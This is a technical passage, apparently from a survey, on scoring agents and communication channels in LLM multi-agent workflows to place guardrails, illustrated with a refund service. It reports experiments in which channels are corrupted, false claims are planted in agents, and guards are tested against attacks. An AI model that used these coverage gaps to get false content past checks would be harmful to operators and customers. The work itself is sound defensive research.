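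Lu and colleagues ran the comparison on four benchmarks. PlanCraft has tasks about crafting items in a game based on Minecraft, WorkBench covers office tasks such as scheduling and email, BrowseComp-Plus has research questions about a fixed collection of documents, and LiveCodeBench uses problems from programming contests. Each team had four or five workers running on GPT-5.4. The workers either worked independently, shared findings with one another, reported to an orchestrator, or both shared findings and reported to an orchestrator. The comparison used 100 tasks per benchmark to score the agents and another 200 to test the rankings.

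The table gives the cost of the leave-one-out runs on PlanCraft, averaged over the four arrangements.

| Intervention | What a large effect means | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Removal | The workflow cannot manage without the agent | $57 |
| Imagined removal | A model predicts that it could not manage | $0.81 |
| Model replacement | The agent's work depends on which model it uses | $48 |
| Prompt optimisation | Better instructions would change the result | $112 |

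An agent can score very differently under removal and prompt optimisation. On LiveCodeBench, only the Coder can edit the team's solution. In teams without an orchestrator, the Coder was indispensable, and its Shapley value under removal was −0.62 or −0.64, by far the largest in magnitude of any worker. A better prompt hardly improved it, and its Shapley value under prompt optimisation was only 0.02 to 0.03.

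Rankings from model replacement also depend on the substitute. Lu and colleagues tried five substitutes on PlanCraft, and the rankings varied, especially among the less important agents. The smallest substitute, a 3-billion-parameter model, took almost no useful actions, so replacing an agent with it was much like removing the agent.

### Why removal inflates an orchestrator's score

In every team with an orchestrator, the orchestrator had the most negative removal score, between −0.16 and −0.34. Swapping its model changed success by only −0.04 to +0.03. These teams needed an orchestrator, but a different model could do the job about as well.

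Removing an agent cannot separate these two facts. If a team cannot run without its orchestrator, removing the orchestrator reduces the success rate to zero, so the orchestrator gets credit for everything the other agents achieve. In the three-agent example, C would score −2/3 whether it made a difficult judgment or merely forwarded a date.

The problem is worse when the measure is harm. Suppose the supervisor in the five-agent refund service never approves a refund without a delivery date. Removing the supervisor, the database agent or the transaction agent would then stop all refunds, including wrongful ones. Removal would therefore rank all three equally, although in the earlier illustrative estimates a check on the database agent prevented more than twice as much loss as a check on either of the others.

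Removal scores are useful for planning guardrails that block outputs. When a false alarm blocks an agent's output, the later agents must work without it, much as they would if the agent had been removed. A very negative score on task success therefore suggests that false alarms at that agent will greatly reduce task success, and that correcting the output or sending it for human review may be better than blocking it.

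They can also show that an agent is unnecessary, in which case an operator can delete it instead of guarding it. On WorkBench, removing the agent whose absence helped most, or hurt least, raised success by 3.5 percentage points and cut token use by 26.5%. On the harder BrowseComp-Plus tasks, however, success fell when Lu and colleagues removed even one agent.

### Leave-one-out is usually close to Shapley

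For a workflow with n agents, leave-one-out requires running n + 1 versions, including the unchanged one, while exact Shapley values require about 2ⁿ. With six agents, that is 7 versions versus about 64. Lu and colleagues found that Shapley values took 2.2 to 11.9 times as many tokens as leave-one-out. The difference was smallest for removal, probably because many of the extra Shapley runs use small teams, which need few tokens.

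The two methods produced similar rankings. Their average rank correlation ranged from 0.66 for model replacement to 0.82 for removal. In further tests with other models, they ranked the same agent first in 39 of 47 settings.

Some of this agreement comes from indispensable agents. If nothing works without the orchestrator, a worker's Shapley value depends only on cases where the orchestrator is present. These cases tend to include most of the team, which is the situation leave-one-out measures. When Lu and colleagues recalculated the Shapley values with the indispensable agent always present, the correlation for the remaining agents fell by 0.113 on average.

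Agreement was much lower on WorkBench, where two of the five workers had the same job, handling customer records and email. With no orchestrator, the correlation under removal was 0.50 for independent workers and 0.10 for workers that shared findings. The duplicate worker added nothing to the full team, and most agents had leave-one-out scores near zero, so there was little to rank them by.

Lu and colleagues also tested whether the choice of method affects results. They changed agents in ranked order, from none to all of them, and averaged the success rate over every step. Leave-one-out scored 0.004 lower than Shapley, where a typical score was 0.38. This average understates the differences that matter to an operator with a small budget, because it includes the first and last steps, where every ranking gives the same result. Even so, the largest gap in any setting was 0.040.

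An operator whose agents overlap may still want Shapley values, and there are ways to get them with fewer model calls. *HiveMind* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cuts calls by over 80% by skipping groups of agents that cannot produce a decision and reusing outputs that several groups share. Jiang and colleagues avoid reruns. They use a language model to trace each scored part of the final answer back to the agents whose statements support it, then calculate each agent's share from that structure. On a medical question-answering workflow with three agents, this took 85.7% fewer model calls than the exhaustive method, and the two methods' rankings agreed well (a Kendall correlation of 0.814). But in other workflows, some agents that contributed little did a lot of damage when they failed, so an operator who places guardrails by contribution score could leave those agents unguarded.

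### Imagined removal is cheap but often wrong

*Efficient Leave-one-out Approximation in LLM Multi-agent Debate Based on Introspection* (Cui, Yao and colleagues, 2025) introduced imagined removal for debates in which several agents answer the same question, read one another's answers and revise their own. Cui and colleagues add one round at the end of the debate, in which they tell the other agents to disregard one named agent's response and answer again. The tokens needed for this round grow only in proportion to N, the number of agents. Real removal requires repeating the debate without the agent. The tokens needed for that grow roughly in proportion to T × N², where T is the number of rounds, because each agent reads the others' answers in every round.

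They tested this on school mathematics, exam questions and short biographies, with three to five agents running on GPT-3.5 or the weaker Baichuan2-7B. The results were usually close to those of real removal. In a four-agent debate on exam questions, for example, accuracy fell from 67.1% to 62.2% whether they removed a strong agent or told the others to ignore it. But in a three-agent debate on mathematics, removing a strong agent lowered accuracy slightly, from 76.1% to 75.7%, while telling the others to ignore it raised accuracy to 81.1%.

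Lu and colleagues tested a different version, in which a separate model (the judge) reads the transcripts and predicts whether the task would succeed without certain agents. On PlanCraft, the predictions were wrong in 30% to 52% of cases, mostly because the judge predicted success for teams that failed when Lu and colleagues ran them. GPT-5.4, the stronger judge, was further off than GPT-5-mini. Neither taking a majority vote of three judgments nor asking the judge to criticise and revise its answer reliably fixed the problem.

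A judge can still put groups of agents in roughly the right order while overestimating all of them. In PlanCraft teams with an orchestrator and no links between workers, the rank correlation between the judge's scores and real removal was 0.67 to 0.80, depending on the judge. Repeated runs of real removal agreed with each other only at 0.76 to 0.86, which limits how high that correlation can be. But for independent workers on BrowseComp-Plus, the correlation was about −0.75 for every judge, so the judges' order was nearly reversed.

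These results are stronger evidence against the transcript judge than against Cui and colleagues' extra round, in which the agents answer again. Debaters can also easily ignore one another because each has the whole question, whereas the refund service's policy agent cannot rework a case without the database agent's delivery date. An operator could use imagined removal to decide which agents to test first, but should not rely on it to leave an agent unguarded.

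### Score the change you plan to make

*HiveMind* uses a score for one intervention to guide another. Xia and colleagues built it for a stock-trading workflow with seven agents. It calculates each agent's Shapley value under removal, measuring performance by the return on trades relative to their risk, and rewrites the prompt of the lowest-scoring agent. But an agent might score low because its job is unimportant, in which case a better prompt will achieve little.

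Lu and colleagues compared this way of choosing agents with scores based on prompt optimisation itself. They generated an improved prompt for every agent, then measured the effect of using each one. The table shows average task success after improving only the top-ranked agent's prompt.

| Score used to choose the agent | Task success |
|---|---|
| Shapley value under removal | 44.2% |
| Leave-one-out under prompt optimisation | 48.0% |
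| Shapley value under prompt optimisation | 49.1% |

The matching scores were also better when Lu and colleagues improved two or three agents. The advantage was largest on WorkBench, where improving the one agent chosen using the matching score raised success by 11 points, compared with 4 points using the removal score. It was smaller and less consistent on BrowseComp-Plus, where better prompts helped less overall. Leave-one-out under prompt optimisation used 12% fewer tokens than the removal-based method and 79% fewer than the Shapley version.

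### Measure the harm that a guardrail prevents

Lu and colleagues did not test guardrails. But if a score works best when it measures the planned change, it is reasonable to infer that the right score for placing a guardrail is the harm prevented by adding that guardrail to the agent. In the notation of the placement problem, where L(S) is the expected loss when checks cover the agents in S, agent i's leave-one-out score would be

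L(∅) − L({i})

This is the framework with a guardrail as the intervention and money saved as the measure.

Tang, Mei and colleagues (2026) scored harm in this way in *Interpreting Emergent Extreme Events in Multi-Agent Systems*. They simulated an economy, a stock market and a social network, each with 10 or 20 agents. When a simulation ended in an extreme event, such as a surge in market volatility, they reran it, replacing some actions with safe ones that experts had chosen. They used the resulting changes in risk to estimate a Shapley value for each action.

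Replacing the highest-scoring actions usually reduced the risk. In the stock market with GPT-4o mini agents, replacing the top ten cut it by 60%, compared with 1% for ten random actions. It worked less well in the economy with Qwen-Plus agents, where replacing the top ten cut risk by 1% and replacing only the top three raised it by 32%. Swapping a harmful action for a safe one is what an ideal guardrail would do, but a real guardrail also has to recognise the harmful action and may interfere with harmless ones. An operator should therefore test the guardrail it intends to use:

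1. Collect two sets of requests, one with realistic faults and one without. Put each fault where it would really enter. A false delivery date belongs in the stored record, so that the test shows which agents' checks can catch it on the way through.
2. Run both sets with no guardrail, using mock tools in place of real payments, and record the loss.
3. Add the guardrail to one agent, with the response it would have in service, and run the same requests again. Then move it to the next agent.
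4. Weight the results by how often faults occur in real traffic, and subtract the loss with the guardrail from the loss without it.

The requests without faults are essential because they show whether a guard disrupts normal work. In one AgentDojo experiment in *CT0* (2026), a guard cut successful attacks from 16 to 4 out of 64, but it also cut completed harmless tasks from 23 to 13 out of 32. With another guard, 2 attacks succeeded and the agent completed 22 harmless tasks. A test that recorded only attacks would have made the two guards look similar. In a preliminary test of a single auditor by Wang and colleagues, accuracy in the chain was 91.5% normally, 67.9% under attack and 81.8% under attack with the auditor, so the auditor restored 59% of the accuracy lost to the attack. They did not test the auditor without an attack, so these results do not show how much it would reduce accuracy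 on normal requests.

Suppose the shop tests the delivery-date check on the database agent with 200 false records. The average loss per false record is $120 without the check and $36 with it, so the check saves $84. If 1% of real records are false, the check saves an average of 84 cents per refund, the same as the earlier estimate. The test replaces separate guesses about the average loss and the detection rate with one measurement.

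The saving depends on what happens after a false alarm. At the earlier rate of 2%, false alarms cost about 1 cent per refund in staff time. If the guardrail blocks the refund instead, and each wrongly refused customer costs the shop $20, false alarms cost about 40 cents per refund, nearly half of what the check saves.

Two hundred faults are enough for a rough ranking. Each false record in this example costs either $180 or nothing, so the 95% margin of error on the $84 saving is about ±$12. Scoring all five agents takes six versions of the workflow, each run on 200 faulty and 200 clean requests, for a total of 2,400 runs. At 27 seconds per run, this would take 18 hours in sequence but much less in parallel.

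Leave-one-out treats overlapping guardrails differently from overlapping agents. Suppose the shop could check delivery dates in either the database agent's report or the supervisor's message to the policy agent, and both checks would catch the same false dates. Either check alone saves 84 cents per refund, and running both saves no more. Leave-one-out gives each check a score of 84 cents, although it gave the duplicate database agents zero when each was removed. The Shapley value would be 42 cents for each check. To choose a second check, the shop should keep the first one running and score the other agents again, which would show that the duplicate check now saves nothing.

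## Score the channels between agents

A score for a whole agent covers every message the agent sends, even if only one can do much harm. Ranking channels instead lets the operator check the supervisor's payment instruction without checking its other three messages.

The damage a false message does also depends on which agent receives it. A wrong delivery date can cause a wrongful refund if it reaches the policy agent, but does much less harm if it only appears in the reply to the customer. MESA (MAS Edge Saliency Analysis) ranks channels by how much damage false content on each would do. It needs a graph of the workflow and some ordinary requests, but no record of past attacks.

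### How unevenly harm is spread

Li and colleagues corrupted single channels and counted an attack as successful if the workflow then mishandled a request it had previously handled correctly. In customer service, the average success rate ranged from about 10% in a mesh, where every agent can write to every other, to about 35% in a chain. Channels within the same arrangement also differed, so the worst 20% of channels accounted for 59% of successful attacks.

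Part of this concentration is luck, because the calculation uses the same results to pick the worst channels and to measure their share of the total. Suppose all eight channels of a hub had a true success rate of 20%, and each faced 20 test cases. The two channels with the most successes would still account for roughly 38% of the total by chance, instead of 25%. The reported 59% is well above that, so much of the difference between channels is probably real.

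### Six features of the graph

MESA first draws a directed graph of the active channels, which are those whose messages an agent reads before the workflow produces its outcome. It then computes six features for each channel. In the table, the channel runs from sender u to receiver v in a workflow of n agents. A plus sign means a higher value suggests more risk, and a minus sign means it suggests less.

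| Feature | Calculation | Sign |
|---|---|---|
| Betweenness | Share of the shortest paths between each ordered pair of agents that use the channel, added over all pairs | + |
| Information bottleneck | 1 if u has no other route to v; otherwise 1 − 1/ℓ, where ℓ is the number of links in the shortest other route | + |
| Bridge | 1 if u has no other route to v; otherwise 0 | + |
| Endpoint centrality | Total channels of u or of v, whichever is larger, divided by n − 1 | − |
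| Sender's out-degree | Channels leaving u, divided by n − 1 | − |
| Receiver's in-degree | Channels entering v, divided by n − 1 | − |

The first three features are high when a lot of traffic depends on one channel. The last three have minus signs because Li and colleagues expect well-connected agents to have more chances to compare messages and notice a false one.

A second route to an agent does not always carry the same information as the first. Suppose a developer adds the channel described earlier, which sends prices directly from the database agent to the transaction agent. The database agent can now reach the supervisor through the transaction agent, and the supervisor can reach the transaction agent through the database agent. These detours lower the bottleneck and bridge scores. With the six features weighted equally, the new channel ranks seventh of nine, and the channels that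 carry the database agent's reports and the supervisor's payment instructions tie for last. But the transaction agent never passes on delivery dates, so a false date in the database agent's report is as dangerous as before.

### Two probes on ordinary requests

To find out which messages the workflow relies on, MESA runs two tests on each channel using requests with known correct outcomes. The first removes the channel. The second keeps it but replaces each message with a plausible filler that contains no information, such as "I have looked up the order." Each test records the drop in accuracy:

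removal drop = accuracy of the full workflow − accuracy without the channel

masking drop = accuracy of the full workflow − accuracy with the channel's messages masked

The removal test shows whether the workflow can run without the channel, and the masking test shows whether the workflow depends on what the messages contain. The two can give different results. If the database agent's report never arrives, the supervisor may refuse to continue. If a vague assurance arrives instead, the supervisor may accept it and approve the refund.

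Missing information and false information can have different effects, though. Suppose the policy agent can also send fraud warnings to the supervisor on a separate channel, and none of the test requests involves fraud. Removing or masking that channel changes nothing, so both drops are zero. But an attacker who sent a false warning could still get an honest customer refused.

Masking can also raise accuracy. Chun and Ahmed (2026), in *What Do Agents Communicate?*, masked one kind of content at a time in the messages of three-agent teams. On mathematics problems, masking the agents' reasoning lowered accuracy by 18.6 percentage points in a chain whose agents had assigned roles. With the same model in a chain without roles, the same masking raised accuracy by 18.1 points. MESA would give a channel a low rank if masking it helped, even though its messages affect the result. An operator should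 look at such channels separately and run the probes on its own workflow instead of relying on results from another.

Testing m channels on T requests takes T × (1 + 2m) runs. With 20 requests and six channels, that is 260 runs, or about two hours at 27 seconds each.

### Turn the features into a ranking

MESA replaces each feature's values with ranks between 0 and 1, so that a count of paths and a drop in accuracy are on the same scale. Tied channels share their average rank, and the bridge feature keeps its values of 0 and 1. If a feature has a minus sign, MESA subtracts its rank from 1. A channel's score is the unweighted average of the eight results.

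In an illustrative example, the shop tests ten requests that it should pay and ten that it should refuse. The shop handles a request correctly if the right amount of money leaves its account. The payment confirmation and the message telling the customer-facing agent the decision both come after that outcome, so their channels are not active, which leaves six channels to rank.

Five of the graph features make no difference here because together they add 3.0 to every channel's total. The bottleneck, bridge and endpoint features are the same for every channel. The sender's out-degree favours channels into the supervisor, and the receiver's in-degree favours channels out of it by the same amount, so these two cancel out. The table shows the other three, with the two drops as shares of the 20 requests.

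| Channel | Betweenness | Removal drop | Masking drop | Three ranks | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor → transaction | 4 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.9, 0.7, 0.8 | 0.675 |
| Customer-facing → supervisor | 4 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 | 0.650 |
| Database → supervisor | 3 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.3, 0.7, 1.0 | 0.625 |
| Supervisor → database | 3 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.3, 0.7, 0.0 | 0.500 |
| Policy → supervisor | 3 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.3, 0.1, 0.4 | 0.475 |
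| Supervisor → policy | 3 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.3, 0.1, 0.2 | 0.450 |

The score for the database agent's report is (3.0 + 0.3 + 0.7 + 1.0) / 8 = 0.625. Four channels tie on removal because the shop pays nobody if any of them is missing, but they differ on masking. The database agent sends the right record even after a vague request, so masking the supervisor's request loses only one case in 20.

A 20% budget allows two checks, which go to the payment instruction and the customer's request. The database agent's report gets no check because its betweenness is lower, even though masking it did the most damage. If the operator had kept all eight channels in the graph, every channel would have had the same betweenness and the database agent's report would have ranked first. A minor decision about which messages count as active can therefore change which channels get checked, so the operator should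 treat scores this close as tied.

Ranks also don't show how large a difference is. The step from a masking drop of 0.05 to 0.15 counts as much as the step from 0.15 to 0.30. With 20 requests, a single request changes the drop by 0.05.

### Why MESA uses eight features and equal weights

Li and colleagues began with eleven features and dropped three:

- Semantic non-recoverability compared a message with everything else the receiver had been able to read, to see whether the same information was available elsewhere. Receivers with more to read were more likely to have something similar, so the feature largely measured how much other material they had.
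- Response sensitivity measured how much the receiver's next reply changed after masking. Adding it raised the share of successful attacks on the top 20% of channels by only 0.3 percentage points.
- Consequence proximity measured how few steps separated the receiver from a decision or action. Adding it lowered that share by 4.4 points.

Adding the removal test to the graph features raised the share of successful attacks covered by 14.3 points, and adding the masking test raised it by 19.4. The graph features alone covered 24.9% in the main test. If the masking gain applies to that baseline, the graph features and masking together would cover about 44%, slightly more than the 42.9% that all eight features covered. An operator short of time could reasonably run only the masking test, which halves the number of extra runs.

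Li and colleagues also tried to learn better weights from attack results. They fitted a logistic regression to some arrangements and models, then tested it on others. Their measure is the share of successful attacks covered, averaged over every possible budget, so a random order scores about 0.5. Equal weights scored 0.650 and fitted weights 0.630. The 95% interval for the fitted weights, 0.585 to 0.672, includes 0.650, so equal weights are not clearly better, but fitting weights to attack data did not improve the score.

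The same comparison suggests that nearly all of the improvement over a random order comes from the two probes. With fitted weights, the six graph features alone scored 0.473, no better than a random order. The probes alone scored 0.641, and slightly more with equal weights, so adding the graph features raises the score by at most about 0.01.

### How many attacks the top channels cover

The main test used the customer-service workflow in five arrangements, with three modest-sized models (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-3.5-9B and Gemma-4-E4B). Li and colleagues split the cases into two groups and used the probe results from each group to rank channels for the other. Coverage is the share of all successful attacks that entered through the selected channels.

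| Ranking | Coverage at a 10% budget | Coverage at a 20% budget |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 15.5% | 22.0% |
| Graph features only | 16.9% | 24.9% |
| MESA | 33.9% | 42.9% |

At the 10% budget, the best possible order, which uses the attack results, covered 39.6%, so MESA achieved about three-quarters of the possible improvement over random selection. The true share may be higher, because luck inflates the figure for the best order, as it does the 59%. MESA's coverage does not have this bias because MESA does not use the attack results.

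Random selection covers more than 10% because the number of selected channels is rounded up. In a chain with four channels, a 10% budget still allows one check, which covers a quarter of the channels. Across the five named arrangements other than the mesh, a 10% budget selects 16% of the channels on average. For small workflows, the number of checks is therefore a more useful measure than a percentage.

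Coverage does not measure how many attacks a guardrail stops, because a detector on the right channel can still miss a false message. It does not show how well the ranking works with larger models either. An earlier version of the paper also tested Gemma-4-26B on customer service, where the scores had a weak negative correlation with attack success (−0.215).

MESA also leaves out exposure, so the operator has to consider separately which channels an attacker can reach. In the ring arrangement, about 70% of attacks on internal channels succeeded, but those channels are the hardest to reach. The rate was 5% to 18% on the more accessible channels, which carry messages from the customer-facing agent or results from easily influenced tools. Li and colleagues then let the attacker use only reachable channels and protected the highest-ranked one. Attack success fell from 16.3% to 10.4% in the hub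 but did not change in the ring, mesh and hybrid arrangements, where it was already only 4% or 5%.

### When agents share the same information

The choice of channel matters less when agents share the same information. Li and colleagues measured this in coding teams whose agents all read the same specification, and in debates whose agents all read the same question. In the debates, the average attack success rate was at most about 7%, so there was little harm to prevent. In the coding teams, MESA covered only 1.2 percentage points more successful attacks than random selection, at both the 10% and 20% budgets. The best possible ordering of channels did much better, so some coding channels may be more dangerous than others in ways that MESA's features do not capture.

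Extra routes also make the ranking less useful. In two random graphs, each with seven agents, about 20 channels and no bridges, the correlation between MESA's scores and attack success averaged only 0.19. The correlation was distinguishable from zero for only one of the five models.

A dense graph protects against some kinds of fault but not others. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025) made one agent at a time give wrong answers in a six-agent GPT-3.5 team (*Understanding the Information Propagation Effects of Communication Topologies in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*). They measured how often the team's answer changed from right to wrong, giving less weight to agents with many links. This weighted rate was highest when every agent was linked to every other, and up to 19% lower in a chain. But when Li and colleagues corrupted channels, more attacks succeeded in the chain than in the mesh.

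The kind of fault probably explains much of the difference. If an attacker alters one message in a mesh, the other agents still receive the correct version from the same sender, whereas a faulty sender gives every agent the same false information. A low channel score in a dense graph is therefore no reason to trust the sending agent. The type of model may also explain some of the difference, since Chataigner and colleagues found that fully connected groups of newer models withstood even three biased agents out of five.

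If a channel adds nothing, an operator may be able to delete it instead of guarding it. *Graph-Augmented Large Language Model Agents* (2025), a survey, cites evidence that many workflows perform about as well after losing some of their channels. Finding which channels to remove is difficult. In *Discovering Efficient and Explainable Communication Topologies for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), Li, He and colleagues, a different team from MESA's, removed random sets of channels from automatically designed workflows. Most removals lowered accuracy, but a few left it unchanged or improved it.

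The tool E2-Explainer looks for removable channels by taking them out one at a time. Accuracy alone often fails to distinguish between channels, so the tool also runs each version five times and groups the answers by meaning. If removing a channel makes the answers more varied, that channel's score rises even when accuracy stays the same. An operator with only 20 test requests could use the same method to break ties in MESA's removal test, though it would require more runs.

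### Moving the ranking to LangGraph

Li and colleagues rebuilt the customer-service workflow in LangGraph with the same roles, cases and arrangements. They attacked each channel in the rebuilt workflow and compared the results with the MESA scores from their own software. Across the 41 channels in five arrangements, the rank correlation was 0.71 with Gemma-4-E4B and 0.86 with Qwen-3.5-9B. Within single arrangements, the correlation ranged from 0.53 to 0.97. They left out the mesh because almost no attacks succeeded there in either system.

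So an operator can probably keep its ranking when it moves the same workflow to another framework. The test does not show that the ranking would suit another company's refund service, where the roles might divide the facts differently. Li and colleagues recommend refreshing the ranking after any change to a component.

### Turn channel scores into agent scores

Some guardrails inspect everything an agent sends, so the operator needs one score per agent. That score should count only the agent's outgoing channels. The table applies two simple methods to the example above.

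| Agent | Sum of outgoing scores | Highest outgoing score |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | 1.625 | 0.675 |
| Customer-facing | 0.650 | 0.650 |
| Database | 0.625 | 0.625 |
| Policy | 0.475 | 0.475 |
| Transaction | None | None |

The sum of an agent's outgoing channel scores mostly reflects how many channels it has. Even if all three of the supervisor's channels had the lowest score in the ranking, they would add up to 1.35, more than twice any other agent's total. Li, He and colleagues add up channel scores to decide which agents to keep in a workflow, but they score channels with no measured benefit at zero, so those channels don't raise an agent's total. MESA's scores have no such zero point, so ranking agents by their highest outgoing score is safer than ranking them by the sum.

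The highest score does not reflect how many checks an agent needs. The supervisor ranks first because of one payment instruction, but guarding the whole agent takes four checks per approved refund. Dividing the 0.675 score by four would not correct for this, because the score is an average of ranks, not an amount of money.

Neither method accounts for an agent that corrupts all its messages at once. In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) planted a false claim in one agent of a hub arrangement. The claim reached every agent in both frameworks tested when it started in the central agent, but only 9.7% of agents in LangGraph and 15.9% in CrewAI when it started in an outer one. MESA's minus signs for well-connected agents suit an attack on a single message, but they can understate the danger of a compromised supervisor. An operator worried about that kind of attack should corrupt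 all of an agent's outgoing channels together and measure the loss directly.

The transaction agent has no score because its only message comes after the payment. The payment is a tool call, not a message between agents, so MESA does not rank it. The database agent's lookup, which brings in the false delivery date, is unranked for the same reason. The operator has to consider checks on these tool calls alongside the ranked channels.

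## Choose how many agents to guard and measure what is lost

A ranking puts agents or channels in order but doesn't determine how many to guard. It also usually scores each one as if it would be the only one guarded. Two checks along the same path often catch the same fault, so guarding the top k can waste part of the budget.

### Maximise the harm prevented within a limit

Let S be a set of checks and let j stand for one kind of fault. If pⱼ is the chance of that fault in a run, hⱼ is the average loss it causes, and cⱼ(S) is the chance that at least one check in S stops it in time, the harm prevented per run is

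H(S) = Σ pⱼ × hⱼ × cⱼ(S)

The operator wants the set S that maximizes H(S) − K(S) while keeping the added delay within a limit. K(S) is the cost of running the checks and dealing with false alarms.

The earlier estimates for the refund service counted only the faults that each check catches in its own agent. A later check can also catch faults that began upstream, if it has the evidence. In the illustrative table below, the check on the supervisor's payment instruction can look up the courier's records and the returns policy. The dollar amounts in the headings are the expected losses per approved refund with no checks, and the percentages are the chances of catching each fault.

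| Check on | False date ($1.20) | Misread rule ($0.45) | Supervisor's error ($0.30) | Wrong payment ($0.36) | Harm prevented alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment instruction | 60% | 40% | 50% | 0 | $1.05 |
| Database report | 70% | 0 | 0 | 0 | $0.84 |
| Payment call | 0 | 0 | 0 | 95% | $0.34 |
| Policy finding | 0 | 60% | 0 | 0 | $0.27 |

### Why the top two checks may not be the best two

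With a budget of two checks, the ranking selects the payment instruction and the database report. But the checks on both compare dates with the same courier records. Suppose the database check catches every false date that the instruction check catches. Then the two together stop 70% of false dates, no more than the database check alone. The next table shows the harm prevented by each pair, assuming that the two checks for misread rules make independent mistakes.

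| Pair of checks | Harm prevented |
|---|---|
| Payment instruction and payment call | $1.39 |
| Payment instruction and policy finding | $1.21 |
| Database report and payment call | $1.18 |
| Payment instruction and database report | $1.17 |
| Database report and policy finding | $1.11 |
| Payment call and policy finding | $0.61 |

The two highest-scoring checks make only the fourth-best pair. A pair chosen at random prevents $1.11 on average, so following the ranking prevents just 6 cents more.

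A greedy method avoids this mistake by choosing one check at a time and rescoring the rest after each choice. Once the instruction check is in place, the payment check adds 34 cents, the policy check 16 cents and the database check 12 cents, so the database check falls from second place to last.

If checks take different amounts of time, the operator can compare the gain per second. Suppose the instruction check takes 2 seconds, the others take 1 second each, and the limit is 3 seconds. The best set is then the other three checks, which together prevent $1.45, even though the instruction check has the highest score.

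A check usually prevents less additional harm when more checks are already in place, a property called submodularity. Itkin (2026) proves in *How Much Does Correctness Cost?* that this property holds for a model in which agents move towards their neighbours' average opinion and a few correctors pull them towards the truth. A known theorem therefore guarantees that a version of the greedy method achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible improvement for any budget. In a simulation on a random network, greedy placement left less error for the same budget than random placement or choosing the agents with the most links.

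The guaranteed version tries every starting set of up to three correctors, because choosing by gain per cost alone can waste the budget. For example, a 0.1-second corrector that prevents 10 cents of loss prevents more per second than a 1-second corrector that prevents 84 cents (100 cents versus 84). With a 1-second limit, choosing the smaller one first leaves too little time for the larger one. A small workflow doesn't need the greedy method, since four possible correctors make only 16 sets, which a spreadsheet can compare.

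Guardrails can also break the assumption behind the guarantee. For example, if the two identical database agents described earlier both report a false date, blocking only one report prevents nothing. The greedy method would score each check at zero and might never choose either, so the operator should treat the two checks as one item. The guarantee also requires that adding a check never makes the result worse, which may not hold once the operator subtracts the harm from false alarms.

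To measure overlap, the operator can run every check in shadow mode on the same injected faults and record which checks fire on which faults. The operator can then estimate cⱼ(S) for every set from these records, without running each set separately. Because checks in shadow mode never intervene, the operator still has to test the chosen set with its real responses.

### Many modest checks or a few strong ones

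The same budget can buy several small-model checks or one check by a larger model. Anand and Singh (2026), in *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation*, give a rule for deciding whether a better check is worth its price. They derived it for a simplified pipeline in which each piece of work is either right or wrong, and tested the model only in simulation. The better check is worth buying if

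extra cost ≤ λ × (1 − g) × μ × extra catch rate

Here λ is the loss from a bad result, μ is the chance that the incoming work is bad, and g is the chance that the receiving agent makes a mistake of its own. The formula includes the factor 1 − g because catching a bad input prevents no loss if the receiving agent spoils the result anyway.

Suppose a small model catches 50% of false dates and a larger one catches 70% for 0.6 cents more per check. With λ at $120, μ at 1% and g close to zero, the larger model prevents another 24 cents of loss per check, far more than its extra cost. An upstream check that removed 70% of false dates would lower μ to 0.3% and the gain to about 7 cents. If that upstream check used the same courier records, the gain could be zero, because the remaining faults might be the ones both checks miss.

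In the model, an agent still makes errors at its own rate, g, even with a perfect check on everything it receives. For the refund service, a check on the instruction to the transaction agent therefore cannot replace a check on the payment call itself.

Whether a larger model checks better depends on the task. Itkin gave Qwen3 models of different sizes some evidence and two candidate answers, and measured the probability they gave to the correct one. That probability rose from 0.86 with 0.6 billion parameters to 0.94 with 1.7 billion, then levelled off at about 0.96 up to 32 billion. For this kind of fact-checking, several checks by smaller models are a better use of money than one check by a large model. When the task was to predict what a program would print, the 14-billion-parameter model reached 0.72, but the 1.7-billion-parameter model did no better than guessing, so many checks by models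 that small would be useless. Matching a delivery date to a record is probably more like the first task, while deciding whether an unusual case qualifies for an exception may need a larger model.

Several copies of one model also tend to fail on the same cases. When Itkin used Qwen3-4B agents as correctors, the number of correct agents varied 4.7 times as much between trials as it would have if their errors were independent. Two checks that each catch 70% of faults would together catch 91% if their errors were independent, but only 70% if they always missed the same faults.

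### What CAIR's guardrail test found

To test whether a ranking can save time, Giloni and colleagues applied their toxicity suite to only the top-ranked half of the agents in nine workflows and compared this with guarding every agent. They then repeated the test with CFI, the statistical ranking used as the reference for judging CAIR. Effectiveness is the rate of non-toxic outputs relative to the rate when every agent is guarded.

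| Arrangement | Effectiveness with CAIR | Time saved with CAIR | Effectiveness with CFI | Time saved with CFI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator | −13.20% | 17.92% | −17.71% | 14.72% |
| Router | −2.22% | 39.75% | −3.89% | 36.52% |
| Sequential | +1.13% | 25.49% | −11.75% | 28.24% |
| Overall | −4.76% | 27.72% | −11.12% | 26.49% |

The fall was 4.76% overall but much larger in orchestrator workflows, which also saved the least time. An orchestrator almost always ranks in the top half, and guarding it takes many checks because it acts between the other agents' turns. In a workflow of six or seven agents, guarding the top half also leaves most of the workers that write the text unguarded.

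The time saved is a share of the running time with every agent guarded. If guarding every agent tripled the running time, as Giloni and colleagues warn it could, a 27.72% saving would still leave a request taking about 2.2 times as long as with no guardrails.

CFI was the worse guide in all three arrangements. Agreement with CFI did not lead to better guardrail placement, so there is less reason to judge a ranking by that agreement.

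In sequential workflows, the effectiveness of CAIR and CFI differed by almost 13 percentage points, which is hard to explain by their rankings alone. Across the full dataset, the two methods chose the same top three agents in 76% of sequential functions, and these workflows have only five or six agents, so both methods would usually guard much the same half of the agents. With nine workflows split among three arrangements, a few unusual requests could account for much of the difference. The 1.13% gain from guarding fewer agents is probably also due to chance.

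The reported comparison does not include guarding a randomly chosen half of the agents, so we cannot tell how much of the result comes from the ranking and how much from running fewer checks. It also does not include checking only the final output. That is a serious alternative here because toxic text is visible in the final output, where one round of checks might remove most of it. It would be a weaker alternative for wrongful refunds, where the final reply can look normal.

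### How much protection a detector allows

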